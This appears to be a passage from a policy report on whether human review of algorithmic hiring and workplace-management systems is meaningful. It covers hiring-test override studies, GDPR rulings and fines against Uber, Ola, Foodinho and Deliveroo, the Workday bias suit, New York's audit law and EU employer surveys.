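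Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6% less time, or roughly six fewer days for a worker who would otherwise have stayed 99. The firms also measured output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and there was no sign that managers were giving up length of stay to get more productive workers.

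This finding casts doubt on the hope that human reviewers will correct wrongful rejections, because doing so means hiring applicants the system rated red. But the study compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it doesn't show that making none would have been best. The few exceptions that cautious managers made may have included the good ones. In signal detection terms, the managers who made many exceptions had a low threshold for overriding the system but weren't sensitive enough to applicant quality to justify it.

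Hoffman and colleagues also studied individual exceptions by comparing higher-rated applicants who were passed over, but hired in a later month, with the lower-rated people hired first. Those passed over for a red-rated applicant stayed about 12% to 14% longer than that applicant. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, which could be chance. This is fairly good evidence that preferring red-rated applicants was usually a mistake, but little evidence either way about preferring yellows to greens. Even the first result may be somewhat exaggerated, because the comparison includes only passed-over applicants whom a manager later decided to hire, and they may have been better than the rest.

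The firms did not record job offers either, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because every green-rated applicant turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green-rated applicants as hires, where such refusals are a less likely explanation.

On balance, the study is evidence against uninformed overrides rather than overrides in general. These managers had little chance to gain knowledge that would improve on the test. The work was simple and solitary, and they generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' judgement to be worth more in skilled jobs. The study also judged exceptions mainly by how long people stayed, so a manager who overruled the test because it treated older applicants unfairly would have got no credit unless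 the person hired also stayed longer.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit overrides, especially by managers who make many, or give managers more feedback about the people they hire. A limit would fit badly with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which gives the overseer of a high-risk system the power to disregard any output, though giving feedback would not conflict with it. An employer could also ask managers to note briefly what they knew that the system did not, and later check which kinds of reasons led to good decisions.

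### What the companies' records leave out

These studies have a big advantage over the experiments because the people in them had real jobs to fill, and most had no reason to behave differently for a researcher. The disadvantage is that each study used something the company happened to record instead of measuring whether a decision was correct. The Jobindex study used gender balance, the PSG study mainly used offers and a month's employment, and the study of 15 firms used how long hires stayed.

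The studies also cover few companies and a narrow range of hiring. The interview experiment involved one recruitment firm, one country and one type of job. Jabarian thinks voice AI in its present form probably suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works. A recruiter who hires three senior claims handlers a year works under quite different conditions.

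The companies also decided which researchers got access. One of the Jobindex study's two authors works at Jobindex. PSG supplied the data for the interview experiment but had no role in the analysis, and the researchers publicly registered their plans. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company and a five-year research partnership. Hoffman and colleagues got their data from the company that sells the hiring test, which would benefit from a finding that managers should follow it. These ties are no reason to dismiss the results, and there would be hardly any results without such arrangements. But an employer that suspects its reviewers approve everything without reading it has little reason to invite researchers, so the published cases probably show better oversight than is typical.

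Jobindex could easily test whether the AI's list improves recruiters' later searches if it hid the list for a random selection of vacancies.

### Evaluating staff and allocating work

Much less is known about managers who use these systems on people already in work. The European Parliament's resolution of December 2025 drew on a study by Barbara De Micheli and colleagues for the Parliament's research service. The study distinguishes three levels of automation. In AI-assisted management, a dashboard might display performance figures for a manager to interpret. In AI-augmented management, software might propose a roster for a manager to review and approve. In AI-automated management, software assigns work or evaluates workers with little or no human intervention. The study finds that most current systems assist or augment managers rather than replace them.

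This is only mildly reassuring. The levels describe how a company has divided up the task on paper, so a roster that a supervisor approves without reading would still count as augmented. The finding also comes from earlier research and five interviews, not from watching supervisors at work. The study reports that managers worry about unclear accountability and about not understanding the tools' logic, which would be surprising if they were in charge of the result, as they are supposed to be.

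It also finds that these systems often make work more intense even where a person oversees them. The study cites a Swedish transport company whose scheduling software optimised pick-ups and drop-offs but did not account for drivers' need for food and toilet breaks. A supervisor looking for errors could check every trip on such a schedule and find nothing wrong, because the problem lies in what the software was built to optimise. Whoever approves the schedule may well have the same targets.

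How supervisors treat a score seems to depend heavily on the workplace. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* describes case studies, conducted with the International Labour Organization, of logistics and healthcare in Italy, France, South Africa and India. According to the European Parliament study, similar technologies had very different effects across countries, and the negative effects tended to be milder in Italy and France, where regulation and unions are stronger. The study also distinguishes managers who use the data to fix problems in the process from those who use it to make people work harder. If an employee's figures drop, one manager might look for the cause while another tells the employee to speed up. A record of human review would look the same in both cases, because each manager looked at the score and made a decision.

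In-depth research outside platform work and warehousing is limited, according to the study. The study gives no figures on how often supervisors override a score, or on whether they are right when they do. Without such figures, nobody can compare how well managers correct evaluation software with how well recruiters correct rankings.

Before a system is running, employers can also consult the people who know what its data misses. The experts and organisations interviewed for the European Parliament study stressed early involvement of workers, along with training and meaningful human oversight. The OECD experiment cited by Social Europe involved workers early, together with managers and works councils, in three German manufacturing firms. Its results were favourable, but they were judgements about designs, which are weaker evidence than a year of production figures, and three firms with works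 councils are hardly typical of European employers. Still, a worker who helps design the system can point out that training a newcomer should count towards the score, so that managers don't have to notice the omission every month.

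## Court and regulator cases on whether a human really decided

Legal cases reveal practices that companies would probably not have let researchers study. An employer can refuse researchers, but it has far less choice when a court or regulator asks how it reached a decision. If it claims that a person decided, it may have to show who that person was and what they did.

The cases are a poor guide to how often human oversight is only nominal. Most concern ride-hailing and food delivery, where software can cut off someone's income overnight and where unions and campaign groups have helped workers complain. Rejected job applicants rarely bring cases. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports little litigation over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use it. A ruling also depends on what each side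 can prove, so a company that reviewed a decision carefully may still lose if it kept poor records.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

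Uber said that the decisions were not automated. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that the two had to agree.

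The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this procedure as human involvement in March 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not adequately explained how the reviewers influenced these particular decisions. It also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the drivers or given them another chance to state their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber described manual investigations by its team in Kraków but did not show that they were much more than a symbolic act. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, then decided their cases based on that conversation.

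The court concluded that the decisions about these three drivers were solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR. It reached the opposite conclusion about the remaining driver. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, he did not dispute this, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

Uber failed to show that the staff in Kraków read the software's findings before approving them, but the ruling doesn't establish that they didn't. The evidence about the interviewed driver was also weak, since an interviewer can listen to a driver after already deciding to close the account. But the court had a sensible reason to give the interview weight, because a driver can explain circumstances that may be missing from the software's data, such as a closed bridge that forced a long detour.

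The three drivers won a right to information about the decisions, but in October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the cases of two drivers. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

In a separate case, drivers had obtained a stronger remedy with much weaker evidence. The district court ordered Uber in April 2021 to restore a group of drivers' accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so the court gave a default judgment without testing Uber's account of what its staff did.

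### Ola's scores and the right to an explanation

The drivers in the other two appeal cases wanted to know how the companies' software affected their daily work. Those who sued Ola asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of trips. The drivers in the second Uber case asked how the company matched them with passengers and set the price of each ride.

Here the companies relied mainly on trade secrets, and the dispute over human review mattered less. Nobody would expect staff to approve each trip. The harder question was whether such decisions affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions* lists assigning rides, rating drivers, and calculating prices and fraud scores among the decisions that met the legal test.

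This could matter for software that allocates work elsewhere, but the insurer's claims handler is less immediately affected than a driver. A driver who gets fewer trips loses money that day, while a claims handler on a fixed salary may only notice the effect in next year's bonus.

Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that Uber and Ola had to tell drivers which factors the software used and how heavily it weighted them at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies could keep some details secret, but could not refuse to give any information at all.

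The court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Uber's interview with the driver took his case outside Article 22, so he also had no right to learn the software's logic. Metikoš finds this reading of the GDPR understandable but too narrow, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch approach gives companies a good reason to interview drivers before deactivating them, but a driver who gets a bad interview has less chance of finding out why he lost his account.

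### The €825 million fine

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over its deactivations of drivers. The case began in 2020, when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the Dutch authority's findings on Uber. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The infringements took place between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

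Uber disputes part of this, saying in CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many drivers lost income for a few days.

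The fine and the 2023 ruling partly concern different stages of the same process. The appeal court looked at permanent deactivations for fraud, where Uber could at least point to a team that reviewed cases. The authority also looked at the earlier stage, when software blocked the account. Even a careful review days later can't undo the time a driver has already been blocked from working. The authority considered that suspension itself a decision with significant effects, because a blocked driver cannot earn on the platform.

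Uber offered some form of human review. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority said such review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and found that Uber's had not met this standard.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum. Uber has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in November, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber and the authority contradict each other on whether software alone closed accounts permanently, and the appeal should settle this. The authority says Uber has since ended the practice, so the fine comes at least four years too late to help drivers whose accounts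 were blocked.

In the Dutch class action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, and that no exception to Article 22 allows this.

### Foodinho and Deliveroo in Italy

In the Italian cases, riders had no proper way to get a person involved after the software had decided. Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, opened its inquiry into Deliveroo on its own initiative and spent two days at the company's Italian offices in June 2019, so it did not have to rely on what riders could prove. It also inspected Foodinho, which delivers food in Italy for the Spanish platform Glovo.

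Foodinho and Deliveroo both scored their riders and let those with higher scores book shifts first. Foodinho's score depended partly on customer feedback, while Deliveroo's depended on whether riders turned up for booked sessions and worked at the busiest times. Riders with low scores could find only quiet hours left.

The authority decided both cases in summer 2021. It fined Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million for data protection breaches, including both firms' failure to give riders the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, such as human intervention. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) reports that Foodinho also had to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate.

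A court in Bologna had already found such discrimination at Deliveroo in December 2020. Deliveroo's ranking treated a rider who missed a session to strike the same as one who simply didn't show up. A supervisor who asked why the rider was absent would have known the difference, which is a good practical argument for letting people contest a score.

In 2022, Foodinho deactivated a rider's account after a fatal road accident, prompting a second investigation of the platform, according to ID Tech's *Finding GDPR Violations, Italian Regulator Preemptively Prohibits Firm's Use of Facial Recognition*. The investigation covered the data of more than 35,000 riders. If a person had looked into the case before the account was closed, they could have found out what had happened to the rider.

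In its new decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), Garante Privacy fined Foodinho €5 million. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists Article 22(3) among the provisions that the firm breached, along with many unrelated to automated decisions, so we cannot tell how much of the fine was for the lack of human intervention. The authority also ordered the firm to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback. The authority still had to order this three years after its first order, which suggests that fines of this size do not reliably change how a platform works.

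### AI tools suspended in Nanterre

French courts have dealt with an earlier stage, before any system has judged anyone. In January 2024 the insurer MetLife Europe presented its works council with a plan for several new AI applications. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the council asked several times to be consulted, without success, and then went to the court in Nanterre. The company eventually opened a consultation, but by then it was already using some of the tools in what it called a pilot phase.

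On 14 February 2025 the court ordered MetLife to suspend the tools until the council had given its opinion. According to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the judge considered their use a first implementation rather than an experiment because some of the tools had been in use for several months. The company also had to make a payment, which Ogletree calls a fine.

The order does not address whether MetLife's managers reviewed the tools' output properly. But the council's case was much easier to prove than that of Uber's drivers, because it only had to show when employees had started using the software and when the consultation had finished. A company can hardly dispute those dates, but it can argue for years about whether a reviewer gave a file real thought.

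Other councils have had similar success. In July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended a press group's use of generative AI tools. In a later case in Nanterre, the technology company CS Group France voluntarily halted two programs, Cornerstone Skills and Napta, while it waited for the ruling (CFDT, 2026). But CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* reports that in February 2026 a Paris court found no need for consultation over Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. An employer could reasonably expect courts to treat a tool that ranks applicants or evaluates staff more strictly than one that helps people write e-mails.

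A suspension may also be brief, because the council's opinion does not bind the employer.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known hiring case is against a software vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and never received an offer. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

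Workday denies this and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. If that settled the matter, applicants could face a gap in protection like the one that worried the Court of Justice of the EU in *SCHUFA*.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. But Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent", because they might have delegated their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. As Byte Back notes, she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claim was disparate impact, which means a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it.

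Mobley's complaint said he received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. A recruiter could have reviewed his application at that hour, but automation is a more likely explanation.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the judge found he had sufficiently alleged a common policy of using Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join. In January, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination act doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts share this view.

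The latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs may also sue under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The judge also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as a stand-in for disability. She dismissed one plaintiff's race claim because that plaintiff had added it without asking permission.

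No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or how far employers relied on them. In these rulings, the courts took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decided only whether they could support a claim. Evidence of how recruiters handled low-ranked applications could become important later. It would be harder to argue that employers had left the rejections to Workday if many recruiters regularly opened those applications and advanced some of the applicants. Workday says its tools do not decide, but that would be true only formally, not in practice, if hardly any recruiters did this.

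A win for the plaintiffs would give vendors a financial reason to find out how their customers use the scores. At present, vendors can advertise the time their products save and leave it to employers to check whether anyone still reads the applications.

### Facts that persuaded courts and regulators

| Fact | Case | What the evidence or complaint showed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed | Uber, 2023 | Two members of a risk team | Not enough without proof of what they did |
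| Access to the file | Uber, 2023 | Protocols told staff to look beyond the software's findings | Not enough, for the same reason |
| Contact before the decision | Uber, 2023 | An interview with one driver, none shown for three | Only the interviewed driver's case counted as human |
| Records of past reviews | Uber, 2023 | No examples or figures of conversations that settled a case | Counted against Uber |
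| Authority to change the outcome | Uber, 2026 | No effective review, according to the regulator | Counted against Uber, now under appeal |
| Effect on work and income | Uber and Ola, 2023 | Software scored drivers, allocated trips and set prices | Drivers could demand an explanation |
| A way to object | Foodinho and Deliveroo | No adequate safeguards for riders | Breach of Article 22(3) |
| Dates of use | MetLife, 2025 | Tools in use for months before the council's opinion | Suspension |
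| Time taken | Workday | A rejection in the night, within an hour | Made automation plausible |
| Who screened | Workday | Employers allegedly let the software reject people | Claim against the vendor may proceed |

Contact with the worker has the clearest support, because the Amsterdam court reached different conclusions about one driver whom Uber had interviewed and three whom it had not, although all four faced the same kind of accusation. But the comparison covers only four drivers, and Uber had also told the interviewed driver more about the accusation, so his case may have been better handled in other ways.

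None of these outcomes depended on how many minutes a reviewer spent on each file, and nobody had to establish whether the software was right. The night-time rejection in the Workday case suggests that no person was involved at all, which is easier to infer than that a person reviewed the application too briefly. Article 22 protects the three drivers in the 2023 case whether or not they committed fraud.

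After Uber, the insurer may need more than a job title and a written procedure to show that a human really decided. If the woman whose CV scored 41 complains, the insurer could reply that a trained recruiter with full authority reviewed all 550 rejections. Its case would be much stronger if it could show that the recruiter had her CV open for three minutes, noted why she was unsuitable, and moved some other applicants up that week. An override rate proves little by itself, but an employer that cannot name a single changed decision will have trouble convincing a judge that its reviewers could change one. The recruiter could hardly interview 550 people, but could spend an afternoon phoning the few whose CVs leave an obvious question unanswered.

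The insurer would also need to have kept the evidence. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is much shorter than these disputes last. The Dutch authority's 2026 decision concerned events that began in 2018, and Mobley's case was still at preliminary motions three years after he filed it. An employer that deletes its logs as soon as the AI Act allows may delete its only proof that somebody read the file.

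## What employers know and do

Court cases involve only companies that somebody challenged, so they reveal little about the average employer. Outsiders can check many employers at once only where a law requires employers to publish something. New York City's Local Law 144 is such a law, and it requires bias audits and notices to candidates.

### The search for audits in New York

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers came from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, and wanted to know how useful the law was to job seekers.

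Other counts are similarly low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites 19 audits published in the law's first six months. By September 2024 about 25 companies had filed one, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The three counts probably include many of the same employers, so they can't be added together.

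The study can't establish how many employers broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit could be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 employers used a covered tool, to 100%, if only the 18 that published an audit used one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They list seven possible reasons why a search might find no audit, and only some of them would be breaches.

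| Why a search might find nothing | Would this be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk | Yes |
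| It sends the notice by e-mail or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Probably, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Only the second reason concerns what employers know, and a search of websites cannot separate it from the other six.

The third reason matters most for human oversight. An employer whose recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview has no duty to publish anything, so a missing audit could mean that people really make the decisions, or only that the employer's lawyers wrote down that they do. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use the same model and have different duties because they describe their hiring process differently.

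The published audits are also suspicious because nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally start to suspect discrimination. A tool that advances 50% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of exactly 0.8. Perhaps most tools are this balanced, but an employer with a bad result also has good reason not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, the fine for not publishing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but an audit that reveals a large gap could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case.

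Columbia News Service found that some employers responded to the law by avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. Avoiding the tools removes the risk of biased software, but it doesn't give applicants a better-supervised process. The law does not require employers to look for bias in decisions that people make alone.

### What the city's own checks missed

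Unlike the students, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can question employers directly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

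The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on whether these were breaches, and one company may account for several of them. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

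The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Relying on complaints would make such evidence hard to find, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and most of those who phoned would have reached the wrong office. The department nevertheless declined to study why it received so few complaints.

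Wright and colleagues understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could and rarely did. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Timko and Schmidt and DLA Piper both expect stricter enforcement, though their firms sell compliance services to employers and benefit if employers expect it too.

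A demonstration would be the most useful of these measures for judging human oversight. An official who watches a recruiter work through twenty applications can see whether the recruiter opens the low-scoring ones, which a published audit would not show. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a broader study, with a public report, of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

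### What European companies report

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "mid-caps". According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. Most of the users described their use as limited and experimental.

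The 42% figure is a poor estimate of how many companies manage people this way. According to RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), the survey was meant to cover systems that help managers organise staff, but the most common use was customer service, at 47%. This must be a percentage of the companies that use the tools, since only 42% of all companies use them at all. On the same basis, 36% of users (about 15% of the companies surveyed) monitored performance and productivity, and 30% (about 13%) used the tools for logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

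Official figures for AI alone are lower. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

Definitions and sponsors can make an even larger difference. In Ireland, the Central Statistics Office estimated that 15.2% of enterprises used AI in 2024. A study by Trinity College Dublin with Microsoft Ireland found that 49% of organisations used it that year, and 91% in 2025. Microsoft sells AI, but the gap may have more to do with whom the researchers asked and what they counted. Both results appear in TransFormWork 2's *Final Comparative Report*, a 2026 study of AI at work by unions, employers' organisations and researchers.

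Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports the Eurobarometer result closest to human oversight, which is that 90% of companies said people take the decisions. It also reports that only 2% of companies use fully automated systems. The Brussels Times instead reports that 2% of *decisions* are fully automated. A company that automates 2% of its decisions could still reject thousands of applicants without anyone reviewing their applications, if those decisions are the first round of screening.

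On either reading, the 90% measures what managers believe or are willing to report. The insurer's recruiter who clicks "approve all" for 550 rejections could honestly answer that a person decided, and Uber gave the Amsterdam court much the same answer. A better survey question would be "When did somebody last change a result the system produced, and why?"

The survey also found that 49% of companies do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. This does not show that employers rely on tools they distrust, although Social Europe gives that impression by citing the figure beside the 42% of companies that use the technology. Some employers may do so, but the two figures add up to 91%, so the groups need not overlap. Even a company in both groups may use AI for a customer chatbot but not for decisions about promotion. The French experiments with recruiters also showed that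 distrust is not a reliable sign of careful oversight.

Among the obstacles to wider use, 49% of companies named legal uncertainty and 48% a lack of expertise. Neither figure measures knowledge of the law. A manager who has read the AI Act closely might well name legal uncertainty because the EU postponed the employment duties so late, while one who has never heard of the Act might not. The Commission also has an interest in the legal uncertainty figure, because it presented the planned Quality Jobs Act as a way to give companies clearer rules.

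Managers in larger samples share some of these doubts. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States for the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but they worried about accountability and the tools' logic, the two concerns in the European Parliament study, and also about workers' health. Managers who can't follow a tool's logic are badly placed to judge whether it has improved their decisions.

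### Knowledge of the rules in seven EU countries

TransFormWork 2 examined more directly what people in workplaces know. The Confederation of Independent Trade Unions in Bulgaria coordinated the project, which the European Commission helped to fund. Its partners studied education, finance, health, industry and news media in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Poland and Romania, using separate questionnaires for managers and union representatives. One of the project's stated aims was to support an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work, and evidence of gaps in protection would serve that aim. But employers' organisations from Cyprus, Malta and Romania were also full partners, which makes the report less one-sided than a union survey would be.

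The report describes conditions at the end of 2025. It concludes that social partners' headquarters knew about the AI Act, especially in Italy and Ireland, but that almost no one at company level did outside large multinationals. Awareness of the Platform Work Directive was very low in all seven countries, though this matters less because few of the workplaces used platform workers. In every country, employers rarely consulted workers before introducing AI.

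The project also assessed how far people knew and applied the "human in control" principle from the social partners' 2020 agreement. Its country chapters aren't always consistent with that assessment.

| Country | Overall assessment of "human in control" | A detail from the country chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Known and partly applied | A media respondent called past staff "engagement" a box-ticking exercise |
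| Italy | Known and partly applied | Factory respondents could not check the production data they were shown |
| Malta | Known and partly applied | Two-thirds of finance respondents had no guidelines for controlling AI |
| Cyprus | Known but rarely applied | Respondents in finance did not know the principle |
| Poland | Known but rarely applied | Education and media respondents reported that people stayed in control |
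| Bulgaria | Largely unknown | Industrial employers proposed applying it strictly |
| Romania | Largely unknown | Most finance respondents confirmed that staff take the final decisions |

Some of these mismatches are easy to explain. A Romanian bank can leave final decisions to its staff even if no one there has heard of the principle, and employers' organisations in Bulgaria may know things that individual companies don't. The Cypriot result is harder to explain, since respondents in industry hardly knew the principle either.

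Bulgaria also shows that a legal rule may do little to raise awareness. According to TransFormWork 2, the Bulgarian parliament amended the Labour Code in March 2024, mainly to regulate remote work, and also made human oversight mandatory for automated systems that affect workers' rights. More than a year later, the project found that the principle was still largely unknown there.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

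The project team describes its research as qualitative and does not consider the findings representative of the sectors it studied. This is because some results came from few respondents or organisations. In Bulgaria, which has the fullest figures, 29 managers and 54 union representatives responded across all five sectors, including only five managers each in finance, health and industry. Malta's education results came from two institutions, and Romania's finance results came from one large company.

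Yet a policy brief in the annex gives percentages. It puts awareness of the AI Act at 20–30% of respondents in the countries that use AI least, and awareness of the Platform Work Directive at under 20% across the countries. It also reports that workers had no way to appeal in 35% of industrial cases and only 15% of enterprises provided training on data rights. The brief doesn't give the number of people or companies that any of these figures are based on. The country chapters mostly describe awareness of the Platform Work Directive, so the source of the AI Act figure is unclear.

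Percentages from groups this small would be very imprecise even if the number of respondents were known. The results in the Maltese finance chapter are a third, a half, two-thirds and "66.7%", which would fit six respondents. If four of six lacked guidelines, the true share among similar companies could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

The report's table of official statistics also has inconsistent figures. It lists AI use in Ireland as 20% of all enterprises, but 23% of small and medium-sized ones and 57.7% of large ones. An overall figure cannot be lower than the figures for both groups that make it up. The rows for Cyprus, Malta, Poland and the EU as a whole have the same problem, probably because the table combines different sources and years.

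The percentages therefore deserve almost no weight, and the ranking of countries little. The finding that companies know less than their national organisations is more credible. The project worked through unions and employers' organisations, so the people who answered were probably better informed than average. If many of them had not heard of the AI Act, a small company outside these organisations is unlikely to know more. This is an inference, however, and they answered before the 2026 amendment brought the Act back into the news.

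Companies also had an excuse for not knowing the AI Act's oversight duties, which had not begun, but much less excuse for ignoring the AI literacy duty, which already applied. TransFormWork 2 cites a study by Ibec, the Irish employers' confederation, in which 27% of employees surveyed had received no formal training on AI systems and 81% wanted more training. Training people to use a chatbot is also much easier than training them to recognise when a ranking is wrong.

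### Agreements and other good practice

Some employers have gone further than the law requires by negotiating with unions. In March 2025, Bank of Ireland and Ireland's Financial Services Union concluded a framework agreement with broad principles for planning and introducing AI. The union was in advanced talks with other banks about similar agreements when TransFormWork 2 reported. The agreement commits a large employer to these principles, but they don't specify how much time a manager gets to question an AI score.

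Italy has a wide range of company agreements on digital technology and AI, as well as national sector agreements, but these did not guarantee workers a say. The 2022 national banking agreement covered digital skills and new working arrangements, yet the banks in the study introduced AI without consulting the affected workers or their representatives. In metalworking, unions had not bargained over AI in production at any company, and employers generally only informed them about it.

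The report's most specific example of oversight comes from health organisations in Malta, where respondents described procedures that let employees contest personnel decisions based on AI. Employers had consulted staff before using AI to monitor them, limited who could see the data and deleted it regularly. Unions took part in decisions about monitoring. The report doesn't state how many employees contested a decision or whether any succeeded, so it's impossible to tell how well the procedures work.

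By contrast, Polish media staff had no way to challenge personnel decisions that involved AI or to ask for clarification. In Bulgaria, sectoral agreements did not explicitly regulate AI. The closest provisions were the brewing agreement's requirement for teams to manage digital change and the banking agreement's terms on layoffs linked to digitalisation.

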